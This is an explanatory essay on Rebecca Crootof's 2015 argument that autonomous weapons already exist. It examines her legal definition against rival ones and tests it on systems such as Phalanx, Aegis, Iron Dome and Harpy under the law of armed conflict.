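# "The Killer Robots Are Here": The Argument That Autonomous Weapons Already Exist

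## Crootof's 2015 article and its definition of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, popularly called a "killer robot", is in the loosest sense a weapon that can find and attack a target without a person ordering that particular attack. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and a coalition of non-governmental organisations wants a treaty to prohibit them. Early in the debate, nearly everyone treated them as a future technology. In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, then a doctoral candidate at Yale, argued that armed forces already had autonomous weapons in service, and that people had failed to notice because nobody had defined the term in a way that the law of war could use.

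### The debate before the article

The call for a ban had reached a wide public less than three years earlier. On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report on fully autonomous weapons. The report classifies robotic weapons by the human operator's role. A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only on a person's command. With a human "on the loop", it fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human "out of the loop", it fires without human involvement. *Losing Humanity* applies "fully autonomous" to out-of-the-loop weapons and to on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop.

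The two organisations wanted a preemptive ban, a treaty that prohibits a weapon before anyone fields it. When the report came out, Steve Goose, who directed the arms division at Human Rights Watch (2012), said the ban was urgent because the more countries invest in a technology, the harder it is to persuade them to give it up.

In April 2013 a group of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons. That November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states agreed to a meeting of experts on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. More than eighty states attended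 the meeting in May 2014.

Advocates and sceptics of a ban agreed that fully autonomous weapons were still in the future. Human Rights Watch and the clinic wrote in 2012 that such weapons "do not yet exist", and they told CCW delegates the same in *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher called a ban premature in *Out of the Loop* (2013) because "no such weapons have even left the drawing board", a line that Crootof quotes.

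That consensus was weaker than the two quotations suggest. Schmitt and Thurnher also wrote that the United States had run two "human-supervised" autonomous systems for years, Aegis at sea and Patriot on land. Human Rights Watch classified the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, as "automatic". Crootof lists a handful of writers who accepted that some autonomous weapons were in use, though she thinks they treated these weapons as rare exceptions. Both camps already knew about the machines, and Crootof argued that they had miscategorized them.

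### The law behind the definition

The category matters because of the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), the international rules on how parties may fight a war. One basic rule, distinction, allows a party to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. A party also may not attack soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A second basic rule, proportionality, forbids an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive relative to the military advantage. The commander who authorises the attack makes that judgement, and a court reviewing it later considers what a reasonable person could have expected from the information available at the time.

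An attack can break these rules even if the weapon itself is legal. Lawyers call a weapon "inherently unlawful" only if every use of it is illegal. According to Crootof, a weapon meets this standard if nobody can use it discriminately, if it causes superfluous injury, or if states have specifically banned it, usually by treaty. Schmitt shows how high the standard is with the example of the Scud missile, which was too inaccurate to fire near a town, but which Iraq could lawfully fire at troops in empty desert during the Gulf War of 1990–1991.

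Crootof wrote her definition for the law of armed conflict and for the drafters of a treaty under it. That law rests on the assumption, she writes, that a human being ultimately decides whether another lives or dies. Her test is therefore whether a person must take some affirmative action before a weapon can use lethal force against a specific target. She grants that other fields need other definitions. Engineers, for instance, rate a robot by how often it must contact its operator, how well it copes with uncertainty and how freely it can change its plan. She thinks such scales are too fine-grained for a treaty, since they could place two weapons that behave alike in the field in different legal categories.

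### The definition, clause by clause

Crootof defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon system "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets" based on "conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints". A weapon system here means the weapon together with the equipment, people and software it needs to function. It can be made of code, and Crootof counts Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked the controllers of Iran's uranium centrifuges, as an example.

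The words "capable of" make the definition depend on what a weapon can do, whatever setting its operators choose. South Korea's SGR-A1, for example, is a stationary armed robot built for the demilitarised zone on the border with the North. It detects people by heat and motion and alerts a command post, where soldiers decide whether to fire, but it reportedly also has a mode in which it makes that decision alone. Human Rights Watch knew of the second mode but classified the gun by current practice, as a precursor of autonomous weapons. For Crootof, it is an autonomous weapon that South Korea runs in a semi-autonomous mode. Under her definition, a government would have to remove the capability to take a weapon out of the class, even if it promised to keep a soldier at the console.

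The phrase about conclusions and gathered information separates autonomous weapons from automated ones, which only react to a trigger. An ordinary landmine is automated because it explodes when someone steps on it or pulls its tripwire. Crootof imagines another mine that would be autonomous because, after detecting the same pressure, it runs a calculation, perhaps to tell a child from a tank, that determines whether it explodes.

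She admits that this line may look arbitrary. A mine that explodes under any pressure is arguably just a crude version of one that weighs what is standing on it, and neither needs a person once it is armed. She writes that any line based on complexity will have the same problem, which might even be a reason to remove the clause. She keeps it because she thinks some minimal independent analysis is a relevant difference, and because it is a reminder that a program, with limits somebody set, controls even the most advanced weapon. This is a modest defence, but dropping the clause would weaken her argument, because if a tripwire mine counts as an autonomous weapon, nobody in 2012 would have denied that autonomous weapons exist.

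The remaining part of the definition is "independently selecting and engaging targets". Engaging a target means taking violent or disruptive action against it, and the target may be a person, an object or a piece of code. A semi-autonomous weapon can find, track and rank targets and choose when to fire, but a person must act to select the specific target. An autonomous weapon can select the specific target itself, given only a general description of what to attack.

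Crootof explains the difference with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that has two modes for cleaning a floor. In SPOT mode, the owner picks a dirty patch (the "target") and the machine spirals over it. In CLEAN mode, the owner picks only the room (the "battlefield"), and the machine works out the room's size and where to go. A Roomba whose owner never uses CLEAN mode is still an autonomous robot, for the same reason that the Korean sentry gun is an autonomous weapon.

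It can be hard to tell whether a real weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Britain's Brimstone missile searches its path with radar, compares what it finds with a target signature in its memory and ignores whatever does not match. The missile is semi-autonomous if the operator loads the signature of one particular target, but autonomous if the signature describes a type of target. The Israeli Harpy is also autonomous, since it attacks any radar that fits its programmed parameters. Crootof could not establish which kind of signature Brimstone uses. She also does not specify how narrow a description must be to count as a specific target, writing only that the selection must be quite precise.

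Crootof's definition deliberately leaves out several things that people associate with killer robots. A weapon can qualify whether it moves or stands still, whether it attacks people or only objects, and whether or not its owners use it for defence. Crootof regards these as facts about how people use a weapon, which bear on whether a given use is lawful and on what regulations should contain. She accepts that a weapon aimed only at objects carries different risks from one aimed at people. But the same gun can guard a base today and support an assault tomorrow with no change in its ability to pick targets, and a definition that depended on where the gun stood would be nearly impossible to enforce. Leaving out these distinctions makes the class much larger. It includes guns that shoot only at missiles, although campaigners mostly feared guns that shoot at people.

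### Four classes of weapon

The definition gives Crootof four classes, which she sets out from least to most autonomous.

| Class | What the weapon does by itself | Crootof's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | Nothing; a person must be operating it at the time | Rock, sword, pistol |
| Automated | Reacts to a trigger | Traditional landmine, tripwire sentry gun |
| Semi-autonomous | Some targeting functions, but a person must act to select the specific target | Remotely operated drone; guided munition sent at a preselected target |
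| Autonomous | Selects and attacks targets on the basis of information it has processed | Phalanx; missiles that select targets by general characteristics |

The order is a little strange if human involvement is the measure, because it ranks a landmine, which kills with no operator present, below a remotely operated drone, which does not fire until someone tells it to. Crootof separates semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones by whether a person must act, but she separates automated weapons from autonomous ones by how much the machine computes, a boundary she concedes may be arbitrary. She also calls the term "semi-autonomous" somewhat misleading, because in her scheme a weapon is either autonomous or not, though autonomous weapons vary in sophistication.

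### The definitions she rejected or amended

Crootof thought the best existing definition was the Pentagon's, in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the directive on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. Crootof's own definition is largely a revision of this one. She replaced "can" with "is capable of" because later writers kept treating supervised weapons as not autonomous.

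Her main complaint concerns the directive's other category, semi-autonomous weapons. The Pentagon counted a weapon as semi-autonomous if its makers or users intended it to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator had selected. This included some homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, provided that the operator's procedures made it likely that only the intended targets would be in view when the seeker switched on. Mark Gubrud, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, called this "a loophole The Terminator could walk through", since the directive didn't limit how sophisticated the seeker could be. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz replied that a person has still chosen the targets in advance. Crootof sided mostly with Gubrud, arguing that constraints alone cannot make a weapon semi-autonomous because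 every autonomous weapon will operate under constraints set by humans.

The Korean sentry gun's classification depends on this wording. The gun is autonomous under the first category, which covers what a weapon "can" do, and Crootof also considers it autonomous. But a lawyer could argue that a gun meant to fire only on a soldier's order is semi-autonomous, because the second category covers what a weapon is "intended" to do.

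The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text on 25 January 2023 and kept the same basic test. It was described at its release as "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported. A larger revision may follow. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. CSIS wants the new definition to count the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary that he was worried a rapid update might curtail the human judgement of commanders and operators. The deadline fell in early September 2026, so a new text may already have replaced the 2023 wording.

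Britain used a much stricter definition. In a 2011 doctrine note, its Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand a commander's higher-level intent and match a human's grasp of the situation. It classed everything else as automated, however complex its rules. The sentry gun falls well short of this definition in both of its modes, and so would a weapon that learned in the field and chose every target itself. Crootof observes that the definition left Britain's public policy against using autonomous weapons with almost no practical effect. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, argues similarly that no state is likely to want a weapon whose behaviour it cannot predict, and that such a definition takes no account of the weapons actually in development.

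The philosopher Peter Asaro went to the opposite extreme. He counts any automated system as autonomous if it can begin to use lethal force without the "specific, conscious, and deliberate decision" of a person. This includes the sentry gun in its automatic mode, but also a gun wired to a tripwire. Such a broad definition suits Asaro's aim of securing what campaigners call meaningful human control, since the tripwire gun also kills without anyone deciding to. That standard requires people to keep real control over each use of force, though there is no agreement on what this involves. Crootof objects that a definition that treats the simplest landmine and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as equally autonomous fails to capture what is new about the weapons in dispute.

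The same gun is autonomous according to Crootof and Asaro, only automated according to the British ministry, arguably either autonomous or semi-autonomous under the American directive, and a precursor to autonomous weapons according to Human Rights Watch. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that international forums still had no agreed definition. Four months later, Tan (2026) took up the same disagreement in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Whether autonomous weapons already exist therefore depends on the definition used. The argument for Crootof's definition is that it addresses the question a treaty would have to answer, which is whether a person must act before the weapon attacks.

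She therefore concluded that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful as a class, because armed forces already use them lawfully. She also concluded that a complete ban is unlikely to succeed, because states will not willingly surrender weapons that are lawful and uniquely effective.

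## Phalanx and Aegis: ship defences that can fire without an operator's order

Crootof's argument needs at least one weapon that armed forces openly use and that plainly fits her definition. Her best example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles and low-flying aircraft. Canellas and Haga, who also write that autonomous weapons are "already here", date its abilities to the 1970s. In *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, Marchant, Allenby and colleagues quote the US Navy's description of the gun as "autonomously performing" every step from searching for a target to "kill assessment", which means checking whether the target is destroyed.

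### From detection to firing

The gun's radar sends out radio signals and detects their reflections from nearby objects. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the computer then works out whether each object is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects within a set range of speeds, which the crew can adjust. According to Crootof, the computer also checks whether the object could manoeuvre to hit the ship. If several objects qualify, guns of this type generally engage the most imminent threat first. The Phalanx then fires, at 4,500 rounds a minute, unless someone overrides it. According to National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy’s Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun*,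 it destroyed a Houthi missile in the Red Sea that had come within a mile of an American destroyer.

None of these checks identifies the object. Larger air defences often carry equipment that sends a query to an approaching aircraft and recognises a friendly reply, though it can't positively identify an enemy. Such equipment is uncommon on close-in guns. Instead, as Boulanin and Verbruggen explain, operators of air defences generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to mark out zones where it is safe to fire. People therefore do much of the distinguishing in advance, by limiting where the weapon can shoot. The operators supply a general description of a threat, but nobody picks out the particular missile. The gun finds the objects that fit the description, which is what Crootof means by selecting a target.

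### The four modes of Aegis

The Phalanx can operate under Aegis, a combat system that also controls a warship's other defences. Crootof reports that Aegis has four modes. In "semiautomatic" mode, a human operator decides whether to use lethal force. The most autonomous mode, "casualty", is designed for when the operators are incapacitated and lets the system defend the ship without them. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that navies reserve the fully automatic setting for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

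Crootof classifies Aegis as an autonomous weapon because it has a casualty mode. Her definition depends on what a weapon can do, so Aegis would qualify even if a captain never used that mode.

How crews run the Phalanx is less certain. Crootof says in a footnote that they operate it only in semi-autonomous modes. The SIPRI researchers Boulanin and Verbruggen instead assume that close-in guns normally fire by themselves while an operator watches, because a missile that close leaves so little time to respond, but they admit that public information on the rules is scarce. The disagreement doesn't affect the definition, but it does affect the next step of Crootof's argument, that existing use shows autonomous weapons can be lawful. The gun's long record is much better evidence for her if Boulanin and Verbruggen are right than if a sailor has approved every burst, in which case it is mostly evidence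 about semi-autonomous use.

These defences are common. By April 2017 the SIPRI dataset held 381 military systems, of which 154 had some autonomy in targeting:

| What the targeting software does | Systems |
|---|---|
| Advises a person, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Can attack without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
| Advises a person; unclear whether it can also attack alone | 31 |
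| Finds targets for others, on platforms that are almost all unarmed | 24 |

Most of the 49 systems protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. The survey left out guided missiles and torpedoes and concentrated on the largest arms-producing countries, so Crootof's class has at least 49 members. Boulanin and Verbruggen also found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences, and traced the technology to the Mark 56, an American system from the Second World War. These figures are nine years old. A later catalogue by Bode (2021) covers 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated, but it includes only a selection of systems, so the lower number of states doesn't indicate a decline.

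### Seconds to approve

The Phalanx also has a land version, which the United States first sent to Iraq in 2005 as part of the counter-rocket, artillery and mortar (C-RAM) programme. C-RAM systems reportedly intercepted more than 100 rockets. Israel's Iron Dome does a similar job over a wider area. In the Gaza conflict of July 2014, it was credited with hitting 90 per cent of the rockets it engaged, and some Israelis stayed outdoors to watch.

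According to Crootof, C-RAM and Iron Dome identify a threat and recommend a response to an operator, who has seconds to decide whether to order them to fire. She calls both semi-autonomous in her text, which is correct if any human act is enough to make a weapon semi-autonomous. But her diagram of the four classes lists them as autonomous, next to the Phalanx.

After asking whether the simple rule is sensible, Crootof introduces a further test that connects the two. The simple rule is clear, and it would encourage armed forces to build weapons that need a person's command, which makes it easier to trace responsibility for each attack. But a person who has only seconds to give a command may approve the attack without properly considering it. Operators tend to trust a computer's conclusion over their own, and their attention drops as they monitor more machines. Crootof cites the writer P. W.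 Singer's estimate that a person may have half a second to overrule an automatic defence. Canellas and Haga describe an even faster German system, which protects vehicles by launching grenades at an incoming missile in under 400 milliseconds.

Crootof therefore adds that a weapon is "effectively autonomous" unless the operator has enough time to judge what the target is, how much it matters militarily and what other harm the attack would probably cause. She adapted this test from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control's list of conditions for meaningful human control. The committee wanted every attack to meet all its conditions, which she notes would forbid many weapons now in use. She uses her test only to classify weapons, and says that how much time is sufficient will vary with the situation.

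That last concession makes the definition much less clear. The same C-RAM battery might be semi-autonomous against a single rocket fired from far away, but autonomous against a volley of mortar shells from the next valley. Crootof insists elsewhere that a weapon's surroundings don't affect whether it is autonomous, yet the time an operator has seems to depend on them. She could say that a weapon is always autonomous if it can ever attack on a hurried approval. But then a remotely operated drone might qualify too, since nothing in its design guarantees its pilot time to think.

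Iron Dome may count as autonomous without the extra test. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe air defences of its kind as having two settings, one in which an operator must approve the launch and one in which the operator can only stop it. If Iron Dome has the second setting, it meets the plain wording of the definition. C-RAM is a harder case because it has no autonomous mode, according to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, whom Crootof cites. A treaty could avoid this difficulty by defining the class by the simple rule and making sufficient time a condition of lawful use. But a government could then take a weapon out of the class by adding a button that an operator presses by reflex.

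### Automatic or autonomous?

Many people who know what the Phalanx does still do not call it autonomous. *Losing Humanity* put it in a separate group of "automatic weapons defense systems", with C-RAM and Iron Dome. Human Rights Watch (2013) repeated that classification in a review of the Pentagon's directive, describing such systems as sensing an incoming munition and responding automatically to neutralise it.

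The distinction came from Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at Sheffield and chair of the committee whose conditions Crootof borrowed. He defines an automatic robot as one that carries out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment. An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it works in open surroundings and uses its sensors to adjust its movements. On this view, a gun that repeats one job over the sea is closer to a factory machine than to a robot soldier.

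Crootof asks what a "structured" environment could be in a war. She also objects that the same weapon would be automatic in one place and autonomous in another, which would make a ban on autonomous weapons impossible to enforce. An inspector can examine a gun and its software, but can't tell where its owner will later take it. Her own time test is open to a similar complaint, though the simple rule is not. Another problem for Sharkey is that the Phalanx fits half of his description of an autonomous robot, since it follows a moving target by radar and so adjusts its movements to what its sensors detect.

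Still, Sharkey is right that surroundings greatly affect how well these machines work. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) observes that autonomous targeting began mostly at sea and in the air, which are generally less complex than land. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that target-recognition software makes many more false detections when the background is cluttered or the weather is bad. They also note that the naval Phalanx can attack small fast boats as well as missiles, while the land version engages only incoming projectiles, apparently because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is higher on land. These are strong reasons to restrict where people use such a weapon but weaker reasons to deny that it is autonomous, and Crootof has the better argument about the definition.

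Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, treats the Phalanx separately for different reasons: it can't seek out enemy forces to strike, and operators are always there to take control. Both features do limit the danger. But an incoming missile is as much a target as a tank in a field, and Crootof's definition doesn't require a weapon to seek out enemy forces or to be unattended.

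People who disagree about whether to call the Phalanx "autonomous" still agree on a fair amount. The Pentagon's 2012 directive called such weapons "human-supervised autonomous" and allowed their use for local defence against sudden or overwhelming attacks, but not to select people as targets. Human Rights Watch judged that, used in this way, they were comparable to the defences it called "automatic", since both were for defensive use against objects. Sharkey later put such defences in a separate category, weapons that sense and react to military objects, which emphasises what they attack. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human inputs". On its face, that description covers the Phalanx, so the organisation's language has moved closer to Crootof's.

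### Iran Air Flight 655

Warships and airliners shared the Persian Gulf in the summer of 1988, so it was not a structured environment. On 3 July the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship equipped with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board.

Drawing on later research into decision-making under stress, Boulanin and Verbruggen write that Aegis detected the airliner accurately and showed the crew that it was climbing and sending signals on a civilian frequency. But the officers, under great pressure, already believed that a combat aircraft was descending to attack them, and they decided to fire in what they took to be self-defence. Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that human supervision doesn't guarantee safe use, especially if the crew lacks training or the display is too complicated to read in an emergency.

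Marchant and colleagues think the case favours autonomy. They attribute the disaster partly to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect, and argue that engineers could build robots without this weakness. They may be right, but the case is weak evidence for it. Aegis had the right data in 1988, but whether it would have held its fire in casualty mode would have depended on which facts its programmers had made decisive.

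Crootof brings up the flight in reply to opponents of autonomous weapons, who often ask whether the operator, the commander, the programmers or the manufacturer would answer for a war crime committed with one. Some conclude that if nobody can fairly be held responsible, the weapon must be unlawful. Crootof replies that this has never been a test of whether a weapon is inherently unlawful. She adds that existing autonomous weapons have arguably already contributed to breaches of the law, and says that Aegis "may have played a part" in the loss of Flight 655. The United States, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Norway and Spain kept using Aegis, and even the harshest critics of autonomous weapons did not call that use unlawful in itself.

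Crootof's legal point is sound, but Flight 655 does little to support it. The worry about accountability concerns attacks that no person ordered, and officers ordered this one. They could have been held responsible in the ordinary way, whether or not anyone chose to do so. Governments kept using Aegis, which shows that they tolerated the risk of another such mistake, but not that they would accept a similar loss if a machine had selected the target itself. Crootof accepts that liability rules may need to distinguish more finely than her definition does between Aegis under an operator's control and something closer to the Terminator.

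She also overstates how little criticism these weapons had attracted. Defense Daily's *Navy’s Phalanx Cited In U.N. Report Critical Of Autonomous Targeting* noted at the time that the UN report calling for a moratorium on autonomous weapons named the Phalanx as a system that deserved greater scrutiny. That is a milder criticism than calling the gun illegal, but it shows that the Phalanx had raised concern in the debate.

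### What operators can actually control

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), published six years after Crootof's article, examines that worry most fully. It combines the catalogue of 28 air defence systems with a close study of four that had brought down the wrong aircraft. Besides Flight 655, the cases are the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Iran in 2020.

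They found that as designers automated more tasks, the operator went from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. The remaining job was "minimal but impossibly complex": to sit through long stretches of routine operation and then, in seconds, spot the one case in which the computer or the crew had made a mistake. They write that better training helps but won't cure the problem.

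Bode and Watts chose their four cases because something had gone badly wrong, so their study can explain how supervision fails but can't estimate how often. It also relies on public sources about weapons whose operating rules are largely secret. Even so, it seriously challenges the assumption that a person at the console is in control.

Bode and Watts agree with Crootof that the debate has neglected weapons already in service. Crootof treats decades of use with little protest as evidence that such weapons can be lawful, but Bode and Watts think this use has quietly lowered the standard for human control. They want a treaty to require that operators understand how the system picks its targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the choice of target before the system fires. An operator with a few seconds to approve a C-RAM shot would struggle to meet the last requirement.

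## Harpy: a munition that finds its own target

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area searching for a target and destroys itself when it strikes. It attacks the radars that air defences use to find aircraft. A C-RAM operator has a few seconds to question the computer's choice of target, but the people who launch a Harpy never see what it chooses.

Users give Harpy parameters describing the radar emissions it should look for and launch it towards an area, where it flies a search pattern. When it detects a radar that fits the parameters, it dives into the radar. Crootof stresses that the person who launches Harpy doesn't know which radar it will hit, only that the radar will fit the description. Israel has sold Harpy to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) could find no other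 loitering munition in service at the time, although the United States had one for attacking ships in the 1980s.

Harpy supports Crootof's argument better than the Phalanx does. The Phalanx fires at incoming missiles, and a sailor can switch it off. Harpy searches for its target, and Scharre and Horowitz class it among the few weapons whose users can neither watch the attack nor stop it. Klare's reasons for treating the Phalanx separately therefore don't apply to Harpy. Crootof also doesn't have to rely on a mode that crews may rarely use, as she does with Aegis, because Harpy is designed to search on its own.

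Crootof's other offensive examples are less certain. The Royal Air Force called its Brimstone missile "fully autonomous". Crootof couldn't establish how general its target signatures are, but she later cites it alongside Harpy as a weapon that selects its own targets.

The PMK-2 is a sea mine in Russian and Chinese service. When a ship passes, the mine opens a capsule and releases a torpedo, which homes in on a ship nearby. Whoever laid the mine doesn't know which ship that will be, so Crootof counts the mine as autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz agree that it in effect selects its target, though they say only that it is "arguably" closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine. Their caution is reasonable, because a passing ship sets off the PMK-2 much as a footstep sets off a landmine, and Crootof counts landmines as merely automated.

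### Has a person already selected the target?

One objection is that whoever set Harpy's parameters has already selected its target. Roff (2016) makes this argument in *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She writes that a weapon that scans an area for a radar signature or a facial image is automatic, because it is "hunting for a preselected target". She reserves "autonomous" for weapons that can learn and change their intermediate goals after launch.

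An invented example shows how much the parameters settle. Suppose there are five emitters in the search area, and Harpy's users have programmed it to attack one model of air-defence radar:

| Emitter | Fits the parameters? | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| A. Airport radar | No | Airport |
| B. Weather radar | No | Hilltop |
| C. Ship's navigation radar | No | Harbour |
| D. Air-defence radar | Yes | Empty fields |
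| E. Air-defence radar | Yes | Next to a clinic |

A person has ruled out A, B and C, so Roff is right that much of the selecting happens before launch. But the parameters don't determine whether Harpy attacks D or E. If it attacks the first match it detects, the outcome may depend on its flight path, or on which crew has its radar switched on. Nobody has chosen between the two, although the clinic's safety depends on which one Harpy attacks.

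Roff's two examples differ in the same way. A person's face identifies a single target, while a radar signature matches every radar of that type. Crootof's distinction between specific and general targets separates the two. The Harpy's users choose the area it searches but not the particular radar it attacks, much as the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner chooses the room but not the patch of floor.

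The distinction is not always clear in practice. If the users knew that D was the only matching radar within reach, launching Harpy would amount to selecting D. Crootof would still call the weapon autonomous, because it can do more than that launch required, but she would have to admit that the users had made the decision she cares about.

Scharre and Horowitz agree with her about Harpy, but for a different reason. They compare it with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at up to 185 kilometres an hour, so it can search for at least 2.7 hours. Harpy's sensor need not be more sophisticated than HARM's. A HARM is useless unless its crew already knows of a radar to fire at, because it would run out of fuel before finding one. In the example, a HARM crew would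 have to fire at either D or E, but a Harpy crew could fire at the area without choosing between them.

By this test, most guided missiles are semi-autonomous, even those that lock on to a target only after launch. Crootof thinks many missiles select their own targets, but Scharre and Horowitz call Harpy and the PMK-2 "isolated exceptions". They warn that if homing in on something counted as selecting it, autonomous weapons would date back to the Second World War. Germany's Wren torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a propeller, but a submarine crew had already found the ship.

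Their test has the advantage of reflecting what the person launching the weapon must know. But it makes autonomy depend on flight time and search area, and they don't say how much of either is enough. A missile that could search for twenty minutes would be hard to classify. Harpy and HARM differ enough that the missing threshold doesn't affect Crootof's main claim, though it does affect how many other weapons she can count as autonomous.

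Roff's definition of an autonomous weapon would exclude Harpy and nearly everything else in service. But she writes that mobile automatic weapons could "wreak havoc" on civilians, and she wants states to regulate them and ban weapons that learn. Her disagreement with Crootof over Harpy is therefore mostly about whether to call it autonomous.

### Distinction and proportionality

Crootof then argues that people can use Harpy lawfully even though it can't apply the law itself. She accepts that autonomous weapons in 2015 couldn't tell combatants from civilians. Harpy doesn't have to, she writes, because it "only 'sees' and thus only targets radars". As with the Scud missile in the desert, a weapon's inability to recognise civilians restricts where people may use it but doesn't make every use illegal.

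She offers her opponents a better argument. A weapon might be confined to places without civilians, but active and wounded soldiers are likely to be together on any battlefield, and the law protects the wounded. A weapon that can't tell them apart would have trouble complying with the law almost anywhere. She adds that this argument applies only to weapons that target people, so it doesn't apply to Harpy or the Phalanx.

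Proportionality is harder, because it requires a judgement that Harpy can't make. Campaigners argued that a commander can't make that judgement in advance either, since the facts may change between launch and strike. Crootof replies that a commander can judge a set of possible attacks at once if the area and time are limited. The commander must be trained in what the weapon can do and must allow for what might happen before it strikes.

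She put the condition more exactly in *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015), a post on the German international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog. Any action the weapon might take within the chosen area and time has to be proportionate. In the example, the commander may launch Harpy only if attacks on D and E would both be acceptable. A HARM crew aiming at D would not have to consider the clinic beside E. Crootof's argument therefore allows a commander to use Harpy, but the commander must know more than they would need to know to use a guided missile.

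It also depends on the interval being short, and Harpy's can last for hours. A truck-mounted radar moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 3 kilometres during a HARM's flight, but more than 100 kilometres during a Harpy's. A radar that was in an empty field when the search began might be parked outside a school by the end of it.

Crootof wrote that in 2015 nobody could lawfully send an autonomous weapon on an extended mission or into an unknown environment, because too much of what it might meet would be unpredictable. She thought no existing weapon was capable of such long missions, and her example of a future one was a planned robot that would refuel itself by foraging for plants. But Harpy's nearly three hours of unsupervised flight over hundreds of kilometres is already close to the "long-range unsupervised mission" she warns against in her blog post. She gives no figure for how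 long is too long. A commander could stay within her limit by programming a small search area and launching from nearby, so her argument shows that some Harpy attacks can be lawful, but it is much less convincing for an attack at full range.

### The Völkerrechtsblog exchange

Crootof's post replied to Sebastian Wuschka, who had argued on the same blog that any use of an autonomous weapon would violate proportionality. He reasoned that nobody could entrust the assessment to a machine or program it for every situation that might arise in war. Crootof agreed that machines couldn't make the assessment but thought Wuschka was treating the weapon as a commander. In her view, the duty to assess proportionality belongs to the person who authorises the attack, who doesn't have to anticipate everything.

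Two replies followed. In one, also titled *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015), Rieke Arendt, a doctoral candidate at Potsdam, accepted much of Crootof's definition but denied that Harpy meets it. She argued that a weapon needs some "margin of appreciation" to select a target, meaning discretion over what to do with the information it receives. Harpy has none, because it attacks if it detects a matching radar and can't pass over the first radar in favour of the second or third. She therefore classed it as automated.

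This objection is serious because it uses Crootof's own distinction between drawing conclusions and reacting to a trigger. A signal that matches stored parameters looks a lot like a trigger, so Harpy might be a flying landmine. Crootof could answer that comparing a signal with a description is a form of analysis, and that she requires only a minimal amount. But she had already conceded that this boundary may be arbitrary, and Harpy's signal matching could fall on either side of it.

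Even so, Arendt's alternative overlooks that no person chooses between D and E in the example, just as Harpy exercises no discretion between them. If the law is concerned with whether a person decided to attack this particular target, the answer is no, whatever the reason.

Arendt also disagreed about who would owe the legal duties. She thought that if a weapon really had discretion, it would have to meet the standard that applies to a commander. Since nobody can put the final weighing of lives against military advantage into numbers, such a weapon could lawfully make only attacks that were unlikely to harm any civilians. This is stricter than Crootof's rule, but Arendt, like Crootof, concluded that proportionality gives no basis for a general ban.

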